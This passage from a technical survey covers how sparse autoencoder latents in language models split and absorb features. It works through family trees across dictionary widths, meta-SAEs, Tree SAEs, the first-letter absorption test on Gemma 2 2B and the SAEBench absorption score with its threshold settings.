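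Comparing when latents fire can settle some of these cases. Suppose that, on new text, "famous scientists" fires on 95% of the tokens where "Einstein" fires, and "astronomy" fires on 10% of them. The edge between "famous scientists" and "Einstein" then connects a parent and child, while the edge between "astronomy" and "Einstein" shows only that the two latents write partly in the same direction.

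### Families across widths and within one dictionary

The simplest published approach is to look at a latent's neighbours without drawing edges. Researchers did this for Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, comparing dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and found that latents with similar decoder directions consistently had related meanings. But closeness is symmetric, so it doesn't show which latent is the parent. The widest dictionary has a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the narrowest has one for popular tourist attractions and another for transport infrastructure, including bridges. Judging by meaning, either of the latents in the narrowest dictionary could be the parent of the Golden Gate Bridge latent.

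In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) traced splitting by linking each latent in a larger dictionary to the latent in a smaller one with the highest decoder cosine similarity. They trained TopK dictionaries on embeddings (vectors that summarise whole texts) of about 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 machine-learning abstracts. Their three main dictionaries have 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents, with 16, 32 and 64 active at a time. Sparsity therefore changes along with width, and they found that raising either one made the nearest matches less similar.

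Some of the resulting groups look like real splitting. All three astronomy dictionaries have a general latent for periodicity, and the largest adds narrower ones such as "quasiperiodic oscillations in blazars". Another group is probably false. Its general latent responds to luminous blue variables, a type of star, and the largest dictionary adds latents for Lemaître–Tolman–Bondi models and Lyman break galaxies. These topics have little in common except their abbreviations, LBV, LTB and LBG. Nearest matching gives every latent a parent, however poor the match, so the method needs a threshold to exclude groups like this.

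What O'Neill and colleagues call feature families is a separate construction within a single dictionary, based on which latents fire together. They first keep only latents whose automatically generated labels predict their activations well. For latents i and j, they count the abstracts on which both fire and divide by the number on which i fires:

Cᵢⱼ = nᵢⱼ / nᵢ

They discard values below 0.1 and build a maximum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the highest total weight that connects the latents without forming a loop. They then direct each link from the latent that fires more often to the one that fires less often. To find overlapping families, they remove the parents and repeat the process, for three rounds in total. They also merge families that share more than 60% of their combined members.

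The formula gives each pair two values, depending on which latent is i. Suppose a parent fires on 10% of abstracts and its child fires on 0.5%, always with the parent. Dividing the number of abstracts where both fire by the child's count gives 1, while dividing it by the parent's count gives 0.05. Only the first value passes the threshold of 0.1, so anyone reusing the method needs to state which value the tree uses.

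The median family has five to seven members. In the astronomy dictionaries, children fired with their parent about 7 to 12 times as often as with one another, as expected in a hierarchy. In the machine-learning dictionaries the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5, and at the low end of that range the parent is hardly different from another child.

Building families from latents that fire together also misses any child that has fully absorbed its parent, because the two never fire at the same time. Comparing decoder directions across widths is more likely to find that child.

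### Meta-SAEs

A researcher can look for parts that many wide latents share instead of looking for parents in a narrower dictionary. A meta-SAE is a small sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder directions of a larger one. It reconstructs each direction as a sum of a few meta-latents.

Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents, using about four meta-latents for each direction. It explained 55% of the variance in the directions, so the decompositions miss almost half. To test whether the meta-latents describe a latent's meaning, they gave a language model the descriptions of its meta-latents and asked it to pick the right latent from five. The model picked correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% by chance.

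Their best-known example is a latent that fires on references to Albert Einstein. Bart, Michael and Patrick, in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, list its six meta-latents and the six latents nearest to it in a dictionary of 3,072. Four of the meta-latents have a counterpart with a similar meaning among those six:

| Meta-latent | Activation | Similar narrow latent | Cosine with "Einstein" |
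|---|---|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 | Science and scientists | 0.39 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 | Prominent figures | 0.37 |
| Space and astronomy | 0.25 | Astronomical terms | 0.30 |
| German names and words | 0.21 | Germany and Germans | 0.31 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 | none | |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 | none | |

One of the other two narrow latents responds to economics, mathematics or physics (0.39), and the other responds to organisations such as WikiLeaks and Airbnb (0.29). The nearest latents in the wide dictionary are less useful as parents. They include one for Edison, which is more like a sibling of "Einstein".

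The overlap extends beyond this example. Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary dictionary of comparable size, then retrained the encoder. Reconstruction became only slightly worse.

The two methods still group wide latents differently. Bart and colleagues linked two wide latents if they shared a meta-latent, then drew a second graph linking those that were both close to the same latent in the 3,072-latent dictionary. They set the cosine threshold for closeness so that both graphs had the same number of edges, but only 29% of the edges were the same. A commenter on the post suggests the methods might differ because a meta-SAE counts every decoder direction equally, whereas an ordinary dictionary learns more from features that occur often in text.

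A meta-SAE can also show what the latents produced by a split share and how they differ. The researchers trained one on the decoders of all eight GPT-2 dictionaries at once. In the 24,576-latent dictionary, a latent for the word "talk" uses a single meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the next larger dictionary, it splits into seven latents that share this meta-latent. The one for "talk" as a noun also uses a meta-latent for verbs used as nouns, and the one for "talk" at the start of a sentence also uses a meta-latent for imperatives.

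The meta-latent for a capital E in "Einstein" could be a sign of absorption, but the decomposition doesn't show whether a general latent for words starting with E stops firing on "Einstein".

### Several parents make a graph

A tree allows each latent only one parent, so if "Einstein" combines science, fame and Germany, two of those links are lost. The usual threshold can hide this problem. The squared cosines of a direction with any set of orthogonal directions add up to at most 1, so at a cosine threshold of θ a latent can have at most 1/θ² mutually orthogonal parents, which means two at 0.7 and six at 0.4. A structure built at 0.7 will therefore look more tree-like than the underlying relations are.

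At a cosine threshold of 0.7, "Einstein" would have no parent in the 3,072-latent dictionary, where its best match has a cosine of 0.39. It would look like a new latent even though several latents in that dictionary cover parts of its meaning. Bart and colleagues suggest that sparse linear regression might give decompositions similar to a meta-SAE's. The researcher would approximate each latent direction in the wider dictionary as a weighted sum of a few directions from the narrower one, and draw an edge for every weight above zero. This can find several parents for a latent even when each has a low cosine with it.

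Not all of these edges connect a parent and child in the strict sense. For example, a latent for Einstein may fire on a sentence about his violin playing, which may have nothing to do with electricity. A clearer graph would use one kind of edge for latents that share a direction and another for pairs where the general latent also fires when the specific one does, since only the second kind supports a claim about hierarchy.

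### Hierarchies built into training

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds a hierarchy into the autoencoder, whereas the methods described so far look for one in dictionaries trained without it. It divides the latents into two or four levels and assigns each latent below the top level either one parent from a higher level or none. A latent with a parent can fire only when that parent fires.

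The loss adds up the reconstruction errors after each level. With two levels, where x̂₁ and x̂₂ are the contributions of the first and second, it is

‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₁ − x̂₂‖²

plus a term that revives dead latents. The first part penalises a general latent for staying silent where its feature is present. In the two-feature model of absorption, an input with both features has a first-level error of 1 if the general latent fires and 2 if it doesn't, whatever the second level adds. Matryoshka dictionaries, which a later section covers, have a similar multi-level loss but no assigned parents.

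Assigning children to parents that seldom fire would leave many of the children dead, so during training the program moves dead children to parents with a high accumulated loss. These parents either fire often or reconstruct their inputs poorly.

The paper also argues that earlier methods accept too many false parents. These methods accept a latent as a parent when P(parent fires | child fires) exceeds a threshold, a criterion the paper calls activation coverage. One latent with no clear meaning fired on 20% of test tokens and had perfect coverage of most of the interpretable latents. Another fires mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". It covered a latent for political words such as "Republican", but only through weak activations unrelated to time.

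Cao and colleagues add a second condition based on decoder directions. They train a linear classifier to detect the tokens on which the child fires and use its direction, d*, to represent the child's concept. The score for a pair with decoder directions p (parent) and c (child) is

min(d* · p, d* · c)

A pair of latents scores high only if both write towards the child's concept. The latent for political words failed this test, while two latents for more specific uses of time words passed. Direction alone isn't enough to identify the parent either. For the "Monday" latent, one of the two that passed, a latent for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" had a direction closer to d* than the parent's.

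To measure hierarchy, the researchers sample 100 parents from the most frequently firing half of the dictionary and find their children, either from the assigned tree or by activation coverage. They report the share of pairs in which both decoder directions are among the five in the dictionary closest to d*. On GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 latents and an L0 between 32 and 80, Tree SAEs had a substantially higher share than TopK, Matryoshka and matching-pursuit dictionaries, the last of which select latents one after another. Within the same Tree SAE, pairs from the assigned tree did slightly better than pairs found by coverage.

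Tree SAEs performed about as well as Matryoshka dictionaries on tests of splitting and absorption, and better than TopK dictionaries. Matching pursuit did worst. The composition score is each latent's highest decoder cosine similarity with another latent in the same dictionary, averaged over all latents, and lower is better. Tree SAEs scored slightly worse than Matryoshka dictionaries on this measure but much better than TopK and matching pursuit. Tree SAEs also reconstructed activations better than TopK and Matryoshka dictionaries.

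The hierarchy result is less independent than the others because the loss rewards the same alignment that the measure tests. Coverage isn't evidence of a hierarchy in a Tree SAE either, since the architecture guarantees it for every assigned pair. The paper reports that the design leaves more dead latents than other designs and that some assigned pairs still fail the direction test. Each latent has at most one assigned parent, so the tree can't directly represent a case like "Einstein". A latent outside the family could still absorb the general direction, because the firing rule applies only to assigned children.

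Among parent-child pairs with complete coverage, the average absolute cosine between decoder directions was only 0.044 in a Tree SAE and 0.060 in a TopK dictionary. Some of those pairs are probably false, but a faithful hierarchy would also produce low cosines, because the child latent only has to add what its parent leaves out. Decoder cosine is therefore a poor way to find parents within one dictionary, including for trees built after training, although it can find them across widths.

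### Checking a tree

A first check is to run the same procedure on two dictionaries of equal width trained with different seeds, as a baseline for the tree. The number of children per latent is a more useful comparison than the number of edges, since most latents can have a close match even at equal width. If the latents in one dictionary have nearly as many "children" in the other as they have in a wider dictionary, the branching is not an effect of width. It also helps to retrain the wider dictionaries with new seeds, rebuild the tree and keep the branches that recur.

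The researcher should then repeat the construction at several thresholds, perhaps from 0.4 to 0.8 in steps of 0.05, and record the number of latents without a parent, the mean number of parents per latent, and the size of the largest connected group. A sudden jump in the largest group's size as the threshold falls suggests that unrelated families are joining. A branch that appears at only one threshold is weak evidence of splitting.

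With three widths, researchers can also check a family tree by matching the widest dictionary to the narrowest both directly and through the middle one. O'Neill and colleagues compared the sets of descendants from these two routes. Some sets agreed perfectly, but most of those had three members or fewer. For the rest, the overlap generally ranged from 0 to 0.6. Many larger families therefore depended on the route, although differences in sparsity between the dictionaries may explain some of the disagreement.

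Parent–child claims need testing on text that wasn't used to build the tree. For each edge, the researcher compares P(parent fires | child fires) with the parent's overall firing rate. Repeating the measurement while ignoring parent activations below, say, 10% of the parent's maximum would expose cases like the time-word latent and "Republican". Reading a random sample of the child's inputs, including weak ones, can reveal groups based on a shared abbreviation.

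Absorption can remove a parent link from the tree, because an absorbing latent may fall below the cosine threshold and appear to have no parent. One way to find such cases is to check, for each parentless latent in the wide dictionary, whether some latent in the narrow dictionary fires on nearly all of its tokens, ignoring those that fire almost everywhere. The next step is to find that narrow-dictionary latent's closest match in the wide dictionary and check whether the match also fires on the parentless latent's tokens.

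Suppose a narrow latent fires on 98% of the tokens that activate a parentless wide latent, but its match in the wide autoencoder fires on only 3% of them. The parentless latent is then probably a child of the narrow latent, and the researcher can restore the edge between them and mark it as possible absorption. Confirming absorption still requires labels, because an uneven split can produce the same rates.

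## Counting splits and absorbed cases in the first-letter test

Chanin and colleagues used spelling to label tokens in their absorption test. A program can read a token's first letter from its text, so every label is correct and they can count every miss. Each letter is also the parent of all the words that begin with it, so there are many possible children.

The language model has to be good at the task too, because a later step measures how its answer changes when a latent is removed. With ten worked examples in the prompt, Gemma 2 2B named the first letter accurately for tokens of every length, although it was worse at spelling out longer tokens in full.

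### Prompts and probes

The test uses tokens made only of the letters a to z, in either case, with or without a leading space. Each prompt lists some tokens with their first letters, in lines such as "mirth has the first letter: M". The last line omits the letter, so after "dog has the first letter:" the model should answer D. The researchers record the residual stream at the "dog" token, not at the end of the prompt, where the model answers.

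They then train a logistic-regression probe for each letter. Each probe is a linear classifier that separates tokens starting with that letter from all others, and its weights form the probe direction. They train the probes on 80% of the tokens, and all results, including those for the dictionaries, come from the other 20%. Held-out tokens are important because a probe with 2,304 weights could partly memorise its training tokens.

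The simplest way to find a dictionary's latent for a letter is to take the one whose encoder direction has the highest cosine with the probe. To judge how well this latent detects the letter, the researchers use

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the latent's firings that fall on tokens that start with the right letter, and recall is the share of those tokens on which it fires.

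No Gemma Scope dictionary matched the probes' F1. Letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in dictionaries with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in those with a high L0. Mean F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and about 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these values as optimal, because the best L0 differs by letter. For rare letters such as Z, it was the lowest available. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later estimated that the best L0 for layer 12 was much higher than the 25 to 50 range (see section 2).

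### Counting splits

A letter may have several good latents, so the next step uses k-sparse probes. The researchers train a logistic regression on all the latents with an L1 penalty (coefficient 0.01), which pushes most of the weights towards zero. Then, for each k from 1 to 15, they train an ordinary probe on only the k latents with the largest weights.

If going from k latents to k + 1 raises F1 by more than 0.03, the extra latent counts as part of a split. The latents kept this way are the letter's main latents.

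L, for example, has two main latents, because going from one latent to two raised F1 by about 0.08 and each further latent added less than 0.01. N has one, because each added latent raised F1 by less than 0.01. The two L latents are the uppercase and lowercase ones from section 1, numbers 7657 and 7112 in the layer 0 dictionary with an L0 of 105. The labels "uppercase" and "lowercase" come from reading the latents' strongest activations on Neuronpedia, a website whose dashboards for this dictionary use about 4.7 million tokens of text.

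The 0.03 threshold sets a minimum size for a split. Suppose one latent fires on a share s of a letter's tokens, a second fires on the rest, and neither fires on anything else. F1 is 2s/(1 + s) with the first latent and 1 with both, so the gain is

(1 − s) / (1 + s)

The test separates splitting from absorption by requiring a gain above 0.03 for a split. The second latent must cover about 6% of the letter's tokens to exceed that threshold. A latent for a single word covers far less, so it won't count as a split.

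Each count describes one dictionary, so a researcher measuring the effect of width would run the count at both widths and compare the results for each letter.

Chanin and colleagues found more splitting at lower L0 across the Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 latents. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of chatbot personas, cites the Gemma Scope and SAEBench papers for typical mean counts of about 1.5 to 3.0, and assumes 2.5 latents per feature for its own dictionaries. Because this range is second-hand, it is useful mainly as a rough check on a new result.

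F1 can also rise when none of the latents detects the letter well. If it rises from 0.10 to 0.15, the rule counts a split even though neither latent is a usable detector. Cao and colleagues guard against this in their tests of Tree SAEs by requiring an F1 above 0.4 before they treat a latent as representing a letter.

### The "short" case

The missed tokens require a different method, which Chanin and colleagues developed from one example in the layer 3 dictionary with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 59.

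Latent 6510 in this dictionary looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. In a sample prompt with a series of S words, it fired on all of them except "short", even though the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word such as "short" and "SHORT", fired instead.

Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe direction for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 fires on a typical S word. When a latent's decoder direction has length one, its contribution along the probe direction is its activation multiplied by this cosine, so latent 1085 contributes about as much on "short" as latent 6510 does on a typical S word.

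To test whether the model uses this contribution, the researchers removed latents one at a time and measured the effect on the answer. They first add the dictionary's reconstruction error back to its output, so that inserting the dictionary doesn't change the model's behaviour by itself. They then set one latent's activation to zero and record the change in

m = g(correct letter) − mean of g over the other 25 letters

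where g is the model's output score, or logit, for a letter. A drop of 1 in m means that the correct letter's probability, relative to the geometric mean of the others, has fallen by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

Removing latent 1085 lowered m by more than 6, which corresponds to a factor of at least 400. The effect of every other latent was well below 0.5.

This result alone leaves another explanation open. Later layers might recognise the word "short" from latent 1085 and recall its spelling, without using any "starts with S" direction. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment after projecting the probe direction out of the latent's decoder direction:

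d′ = d − (d · p)p

where d is the decoder direction and p the probe direction, both of length one. The latent no longer had a significant effect. At a cosine of 0.12, the projection removes only 0.12² = 1.4% of the direction's squared length, so nearly all of the latent's effect on spelling came from a very small part of what it writes.

### The absorption rate

The absorption rate applies a similar test to many tokens. For each letter, the procedure is:

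1. Find the main latents with k-sparse probes.
2. List the test tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent.
3. If there are more than 200, draw 200 at random.
4. On each token, estimate the effect of removing each latent with integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients as the activations rise from zero to their actual values.
5. Take the latent whose removal lowers m the most. Count the token as absorbed if this latent has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe direction and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's.
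6. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of the letter's tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

The approximation in step 4 greatly reduces computation. With 59 active latents and 200 missed tokens for each of 26 letters, removing latents one by one would take about 307,000 model runs per dictionary.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the k-sparse probe for P has an F1 of 0.82 with one latent, 0.88 with two and 0.89 with three. P then has two main latents. The remaining counts might be:

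| | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Test tokens that start with P | 1,000 |
| Correctly classified by the probe | 950 |
| Of these, both main latents silent | 250 |
| Drawn for ablation | 200 |
| Top latent has a cosine of 0.025 or less | 30 |
| Cosine is high enough, but the lead is below 1.0 | 110 |
| Meets both conditions | 60 |

If 60 of the 200 sampled tokens are absorbed, the estimate for all 250 is 75. The absorption rate is then 75/950 = 7.9%. A new implementation could easily omit the scaling and divide 60 by 950, which would give 6.3%.

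The main latents in this example miss 250/950 = 26% of the tokens, but only 30% of those misses count as absorption. The absorption rate therefore does not measure how often a latent fails. It cannot exceed the miss rate, so a dictionary whose letter latents fire on too many tokens can have a low absorption rate and still be a poor detector. Reporting recall and the share of misses due to absorption alongside the rate makes this visible.

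The test counts each vocabulary token once, however common it is in ordinary text. If P's 75 absorbed tokens include several very common words, its main latents could miss far more than 7.9% of the P words in a typical document.

### Results by width, L0, layer and model

Chanin and colleagues applied the test to layers 0 to 17 of Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 latents at many values of L0. Absorption was more common in the wider dictionaries and in those with a lower L0, with no obvious trend by layer. Results varied widely by letter, and the letters with high absorption differed from one dictionary to another, so a result for one letter in one dictionary is weak evidence about other letters or dictionaries.

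They also trained dictionaries with a standard L1 penalty on the early layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK dictionaries on the Llama model. Absorption occurred in all three sets, which is good evidence that it is not peculiar to Gemma Scope. The L1 dictionaries had an L0 of 25 to 50 for Qwen and 27 to 110 for Llama. Because these ranges differ so much, the experiment can't show which model or design absorbs more.

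In the blog post *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, Jakub Dvořák (kubadvorak) independently reran the test on Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,384 latents at layer 12, which gives an idea of the size of the L0 effect. The mean absorption rate was 3.2%, ranging from 12.7% at an L0 of 22 down to 1.0% at an L0 of 445. Dvořák doesn't specify whether these figures come from the original ablation test or the later version in SAEBench, so they are better evidence of a trend than of absolute rates.

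Some of the L0 trend may come from recall. At low L0, letter latents miss more tokens, so more tokens could count as absorbed. This doesn't make the trend spurious, because absorption is one cause of low recall. But a higher absorption rate at low L0 could reflect more misses, a larger share of misses due to absorption, or both.

The evidence on width comes from only two widths. It also lacks a seed baseline because Gemma Scope's dictionaries share a seed, although the use of many layers and L0 values makes a chance difference less likely. Researchers could compare more widths using an existing set of dictionaries made for studying splitting. *Gemma Scope* (2024) describes this set, which has six widths from 16,384 to about 524,000 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The sparsity coefficients match across widths, but L0 may still differ, so researchers would need to measure it at each width.

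Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for a token's true first letter and setting a different letter's latent to its usual activation. This too worked better with narrower dictionaries (16,384 latents rather than 65,536), and it worked best at an L0 of 75 to 150. The answer changed completely on some tokens and not at all on others. Absorption would produce this pattern, since switching off a letter's main latent does nothing on a token where another latent represents the letter. But the experiment doesn't rule out other causes.

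### How much work each threshold does

Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and give a range for each within which they expect similar results:

| Condition | Threshold | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in F1 for a further main latent | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Cosine of the absorbing latent with the probe | 0.025 | 0 to 0.05 |
| Lead over the next latent's effect | 1.0 | 0.5 to 3.0 |

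The cosine condition is weak by itself. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions have cosines with a standard deviation of 1/√2,304 ≈ 0.021, so the 0.025 threshold is 1.2 standard deviations above zero. About 11.5% of random directions would pass, or nearly 1,900 in a dictionary of 16,384 latents. If 59 latents fire on a token, about 7 would pass by chance, and almost every missed token would have at least one passing latent.

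Raising the threshold to 0.05 would still let through about 0.8% of random directions, or one for every two tokens. Most of the absorbing latents the researchers found have cosines between 0.05 and 0.15, so the higher threshold would lose few of them. The researchers describe the condition mainly as a low-compute filter to avoid unnecessary ablations.

The ablation condition matters most, because it selects one latent that clearly affects the answer. But the rate is calculated without the projection step used in the "short" case. A latent for a single word might help the model recall the word's spelling without carrying the letter's direction. If its decoder direction were unrelated to the probe, it would still have about an 11.5% chance of passing the cosine condition. Repeating the projection on a random sample of the counted tokens would show how often this happens.

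The lead of 1.0 is in logits, so it also depends on how well the model does the task. Dvořák varied Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on first letters by changing the number of worked examples and corrupting some of them. As accuracy rose from 53% to 97%, the ablation-based rate rose from 1.1% to 3.0% with the same dictionary. A comparison between widths should therefore use identical prompts, and a comparison between models should report each model's accuracy. It matters much less whether the highest incorrect logit or the mean of the incorrect logits is subtracted from the correct one. Chanin and colleagues tried both in layers 0 to 3 and got nearly the same curve, with slightly lower rates for the mean.

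The F1 threshold affects the absorption rate as well as the number of splits. Suppose a letter has a main latent that covers 95% of its tokens and a second latent, for words in capitals, that covers the other 5%. The second latent raises F1 by 0.05/1.95 = 0.026, too little to count as a split. Its tokens then count as misses by the main latent, and if the second latent also passes the ablation test, they all count as absorbed, giving a rate of 5%. With a threshold of 0.01, the second latent would also be a main latent and the rate would be zero. Running the test at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 shows how much of a reported rate depends on the threshold.

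### Limits and alternative versions

The test stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. Around layer 18, attention moves first-letter information from the word's position to the position where the model answers. Removing a latent at the word then has little effect, so the measured absorption rate would be close to zero regardless of how much absorption the dictionary has. Chanin and colleagues expect that absorption continues in these layers.

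The rate also misses two kinds of absorption in earlier layers. If two latents have similar effects, such as 3.0 and 2.8, neither leads by 1.0, so the token doesn't count. If a main latent fires weakly, as in the toy experiment with partial absorption, the token never reaches the ablation step. The researchers therefore think the rate is probably too low.

They propose three changes, which can be used separately or together. One replaces ablation with each latent's share of the activation's projection onto the probe direction. If latent l has activation z and decoder direction d, the input activation is a and the probe direction is p, the share is

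z(d · p) / (a · p)

A latent counts as absorbing if its share exceeds a threshold τ_c. This criterion doesn't require gradients or an answer from the model, so it works at every layer and for concepts that are hard to turn into a one-word question. However, it provides no evidence that the model uses the contribution.

Another change is to add up the shares of the N latents that contribute most and compare the total with τ_c. This detects shared absorption, but it requires choosing N, and the researchers see no principled way to do that.

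The last change lets main latents fire weakly, as long as their combined share is no more than a second threshold, τ_m. In the toy experiment, the parent latent's share was 0.22 and the child latent's was about 0.78. This counts as absorption if τ_c is 0.5 and τ_m is 0.25, but not if τ_m is zero, as in the original rate. Chanin and colleagues consider the looser version better for estimating how much absorption a dictionary has, and the strict one better for deciding whether its latents can serve as classifiers.

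Later studies have adapted the test. For example, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) keeps the 0.03 rule but tries at most ten latents per letter. It measures contributions by projection onto the probe direction, averages only over letters whose probe has an F1 above 0.6, and extends the test to families of concepts. Leaving out letters with poor probes makes the average more reliable, but the result can't be compared directly with an average over all 26 letters.

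## The absorption score in SAEBench and its results by width

The original first-letter test stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, and its results cover only two widths. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) adapted the test into a score that works at every layer and applied it to a large set of dictionaries trained the same way.

SAEBench is a suite of eight evaluations. One measures how well a dictionary's reconstruction preserves the model's predictions at a given sparsity, and another uses a language model to judge whether latents have a clear meaning. Two others, k-sparse probing and the absorption score, test whether latents track labelled concepts. The remaining four change or remove latents and check whether this affects one concept without disturbing others.

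The researchers also trained more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs, with widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and target L0 values from 20 to 640. Half of the planned dictionaries are for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and half are for layer 8 of Pythia-160M. The researchers trained every dictionary on 500 million tokens, in the same order. Scoring absorption in a dictionary of 16,000 latents takes about 26 minutes on one RTX 3090, plus 33 minutes of setup that later runs can reuse.

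### Why the score uses projections

Karvonen and colleagues replaced ablation partly so that the score would work in later layers. They also found, by checking manually, that most cases of absorption in some dictionaries were partial, shared among several latents, or both. The original test does not detect these cases.

The new score therefore builds on the projection criterion that Chanin and colleagues proposed as an alternative to their own rate. A latent with activation z and unit decoder direction d contributes z(d · p) along the unit probe direction p.

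### The conditions and the formula

The probes and main latents come from the same procedure as in the original test, except that the limit is ten latents per letter instead of 15. For each test token, let

- M be the sum of z(d · p) over the main latents;
- B be the same sum over the absorbing latents;
- T be a · p, where a is the model's activation vector, so T is the total amount of the letter's direction in the activation.

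A latent outside the main ones can count as absorbing if its contribution is positive and its decoder direction has a cosine of at least τ_ps with the probe. If more than A_max latents qualify, only the A_max with the largest contributions count. The token then has to meet three conditions:

1. The probe classifies its first letter correctly.
2. The main latents supply less than the full amount, so M < T.
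3. The absorbing latents supply at least a minimum share, so B/T ≥ τ_pa.

If it does, its score is

B / (B + M)

The absorption score is the fraction of the dictionary's representation of the letter that comes from absorbing latents. Suppose the main latents contribute 3, the absorbing latents contribute 6 and the activation contains 10. The score would be 6/(6 + 3) = 0.67. The remaining 1 could come from reconstruction error or from the decoder's offset.

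A token that fails the second or third condition scores zero, and one that the probe misclassifies is left out of the average. Here is an invented vocabulary of five words that start with P:

| Token | Probe correct | M | B | T | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| paper | yes | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| plate | yes | 8 | 2 | 10 | 0.20 |
| pen | yes | 3 | 6 | 10 | 0.67 |
| pilot | yes | 0 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
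| psalm | no | 1 | 2 | 3 | excluded |

The mean score is (0 + 0.20 + 0.67 + 1)/4 = 0.47. The original rate could count only "pilot", where the main latents don't activate, so it would be at most 0.25. The paper's plots show one minus the mean score, here 0.53, so higher points mean less absorption.

### What the published settings count

The thresholds became much looser between the first release and the paper. An earlier post, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), also titled *SAEBench*, describes a version that is closer to the original test:

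| Setting | 2024 post | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum cosine with the probe (τ_ps) | 0.025 | −1 |
| Minimum share of the projection (τ_pa) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Maximum number of absorbing latents (A_max) | 1 | width of the dictionary |
| Main latents | must fail to classify the token | may still fire |

With the 2025 settings, the cosine threshold excludes nothing, the share threshold is always met and the number of absorbing latents has no limit. Every active latent outside the main ones therefore counts as absorbing if its projection is positive, however small, so the score can count many small contributions from unrelated latents as absorption. For example, if the main latents contribute 9, twenty unrelated latents contribute 0.1 each and others contribute −1 in total, T is 10 and the score is 2/11 ≈ 0.18, although nothing has been absorbed.

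A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. In Gemma 2 2B, cosines between random directions and the probe have a standard deviation of 0.021 (see section 6). If negative cosines count as zero, the average is 0.021 × 0.4 ≈ 0.0083. Forty unrelated latents would therefore add about 0.33 times their average activation. A main latent with the same activation and a cosine of 0.6 would add 0.6 times that activation, so the score would be 0.33/(0.33 + 0.6) ≈ 0.36.

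The negative contributions cancel the positive ones on average, so the second condition holds on only about half of the tokens. This lowers the mean score to about 0.18. If the total length of the activation vector stays the same, each latent's activation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√L0 as more latents fire. For a main latent that keeps its strength, the chance scores are:

| L0 | Positive contributions from unrelated latents | Score if M < T | Mean over all tokens |
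|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 40 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 80 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 160 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| 320 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.31 |

These values depend on how strongly the main latent fires. If it fires three times as strongly as the average latent, the mean at an L0 of 40 falls to about 0.08. The estimate also treats decoder directions as random, and real ones are not. It is therefore more useful for predicting how the score changes than for predicting exact values. Chance contributions should make the score rise with L0. They should affect two widths about equally at the same L0, because about the same number of latents is active on each token.

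### What the software reports

For each letter, the SAEBench software reports the mean score (called the absorption fraction), a separate full absorption rate, and the number of main latents (called "split features"). A split features value of 1 means the letter has not split.

Output from April 2025 gives these values for two Matryoshka dictionaries, a design explained below. Both have 32,768 latents, were trained on Gemma 2 2B with a target L0 of 40, and belong to the collection described in *a bunch of matryoshka saes*:

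| | Layer 0 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absorption fraction | 0.226 | 0.052 |
| Mean full absorption rate | 0.133 | 0.037 |
| Mean number of main latents per letter | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| Lowest letter (absorption fraction) | Q, 0.003 | V and Z, 0 |
| Highest letter (absorption fraction) | O, 0.842 | C, 0.207 |

The two dictionaries come from different layers and were trained with slightly different losses, though according to the post, the difference in loss should matter little in practice.

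The averages give each letter equal weight, so X, with 103 correctly classified tokens at layer 12, counts as much as S, with 2,860. The paper instead describes an average over all correctly classified tokens. At layer 12 this would give 0.057, so the choice makes little difference there.

The run that produced this output probably used stricter thresholds for the absorption fraction than the paper lists. For the letter V at layer 12, the absorption fraction is exactly zero over 795 tokens, yet four of those tokens count as fully absorbed. If full absorption means that the main latent is inactive while another latent represents the letter, each of the four should score 1 under the published settings, and the mean could not be zero. Five other letters at layer 12 also have a full absorption rate above their absorption fraction.

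According to the *SAE Bench* documentation, the default settings are those used in the paper. The documentation also offers a fixed version of the code for reproducing the published results. The saved output records the F1 threshold of 0.03 and the maximum of ten latents, but not τ_ps, τ_pa or A_max. A researcher should therefore read these three values from the installed code and report them with the score. If the published results also used stricter thresholds, chance contributions affect them less than the table above suggests.

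### Projections without evidence of use

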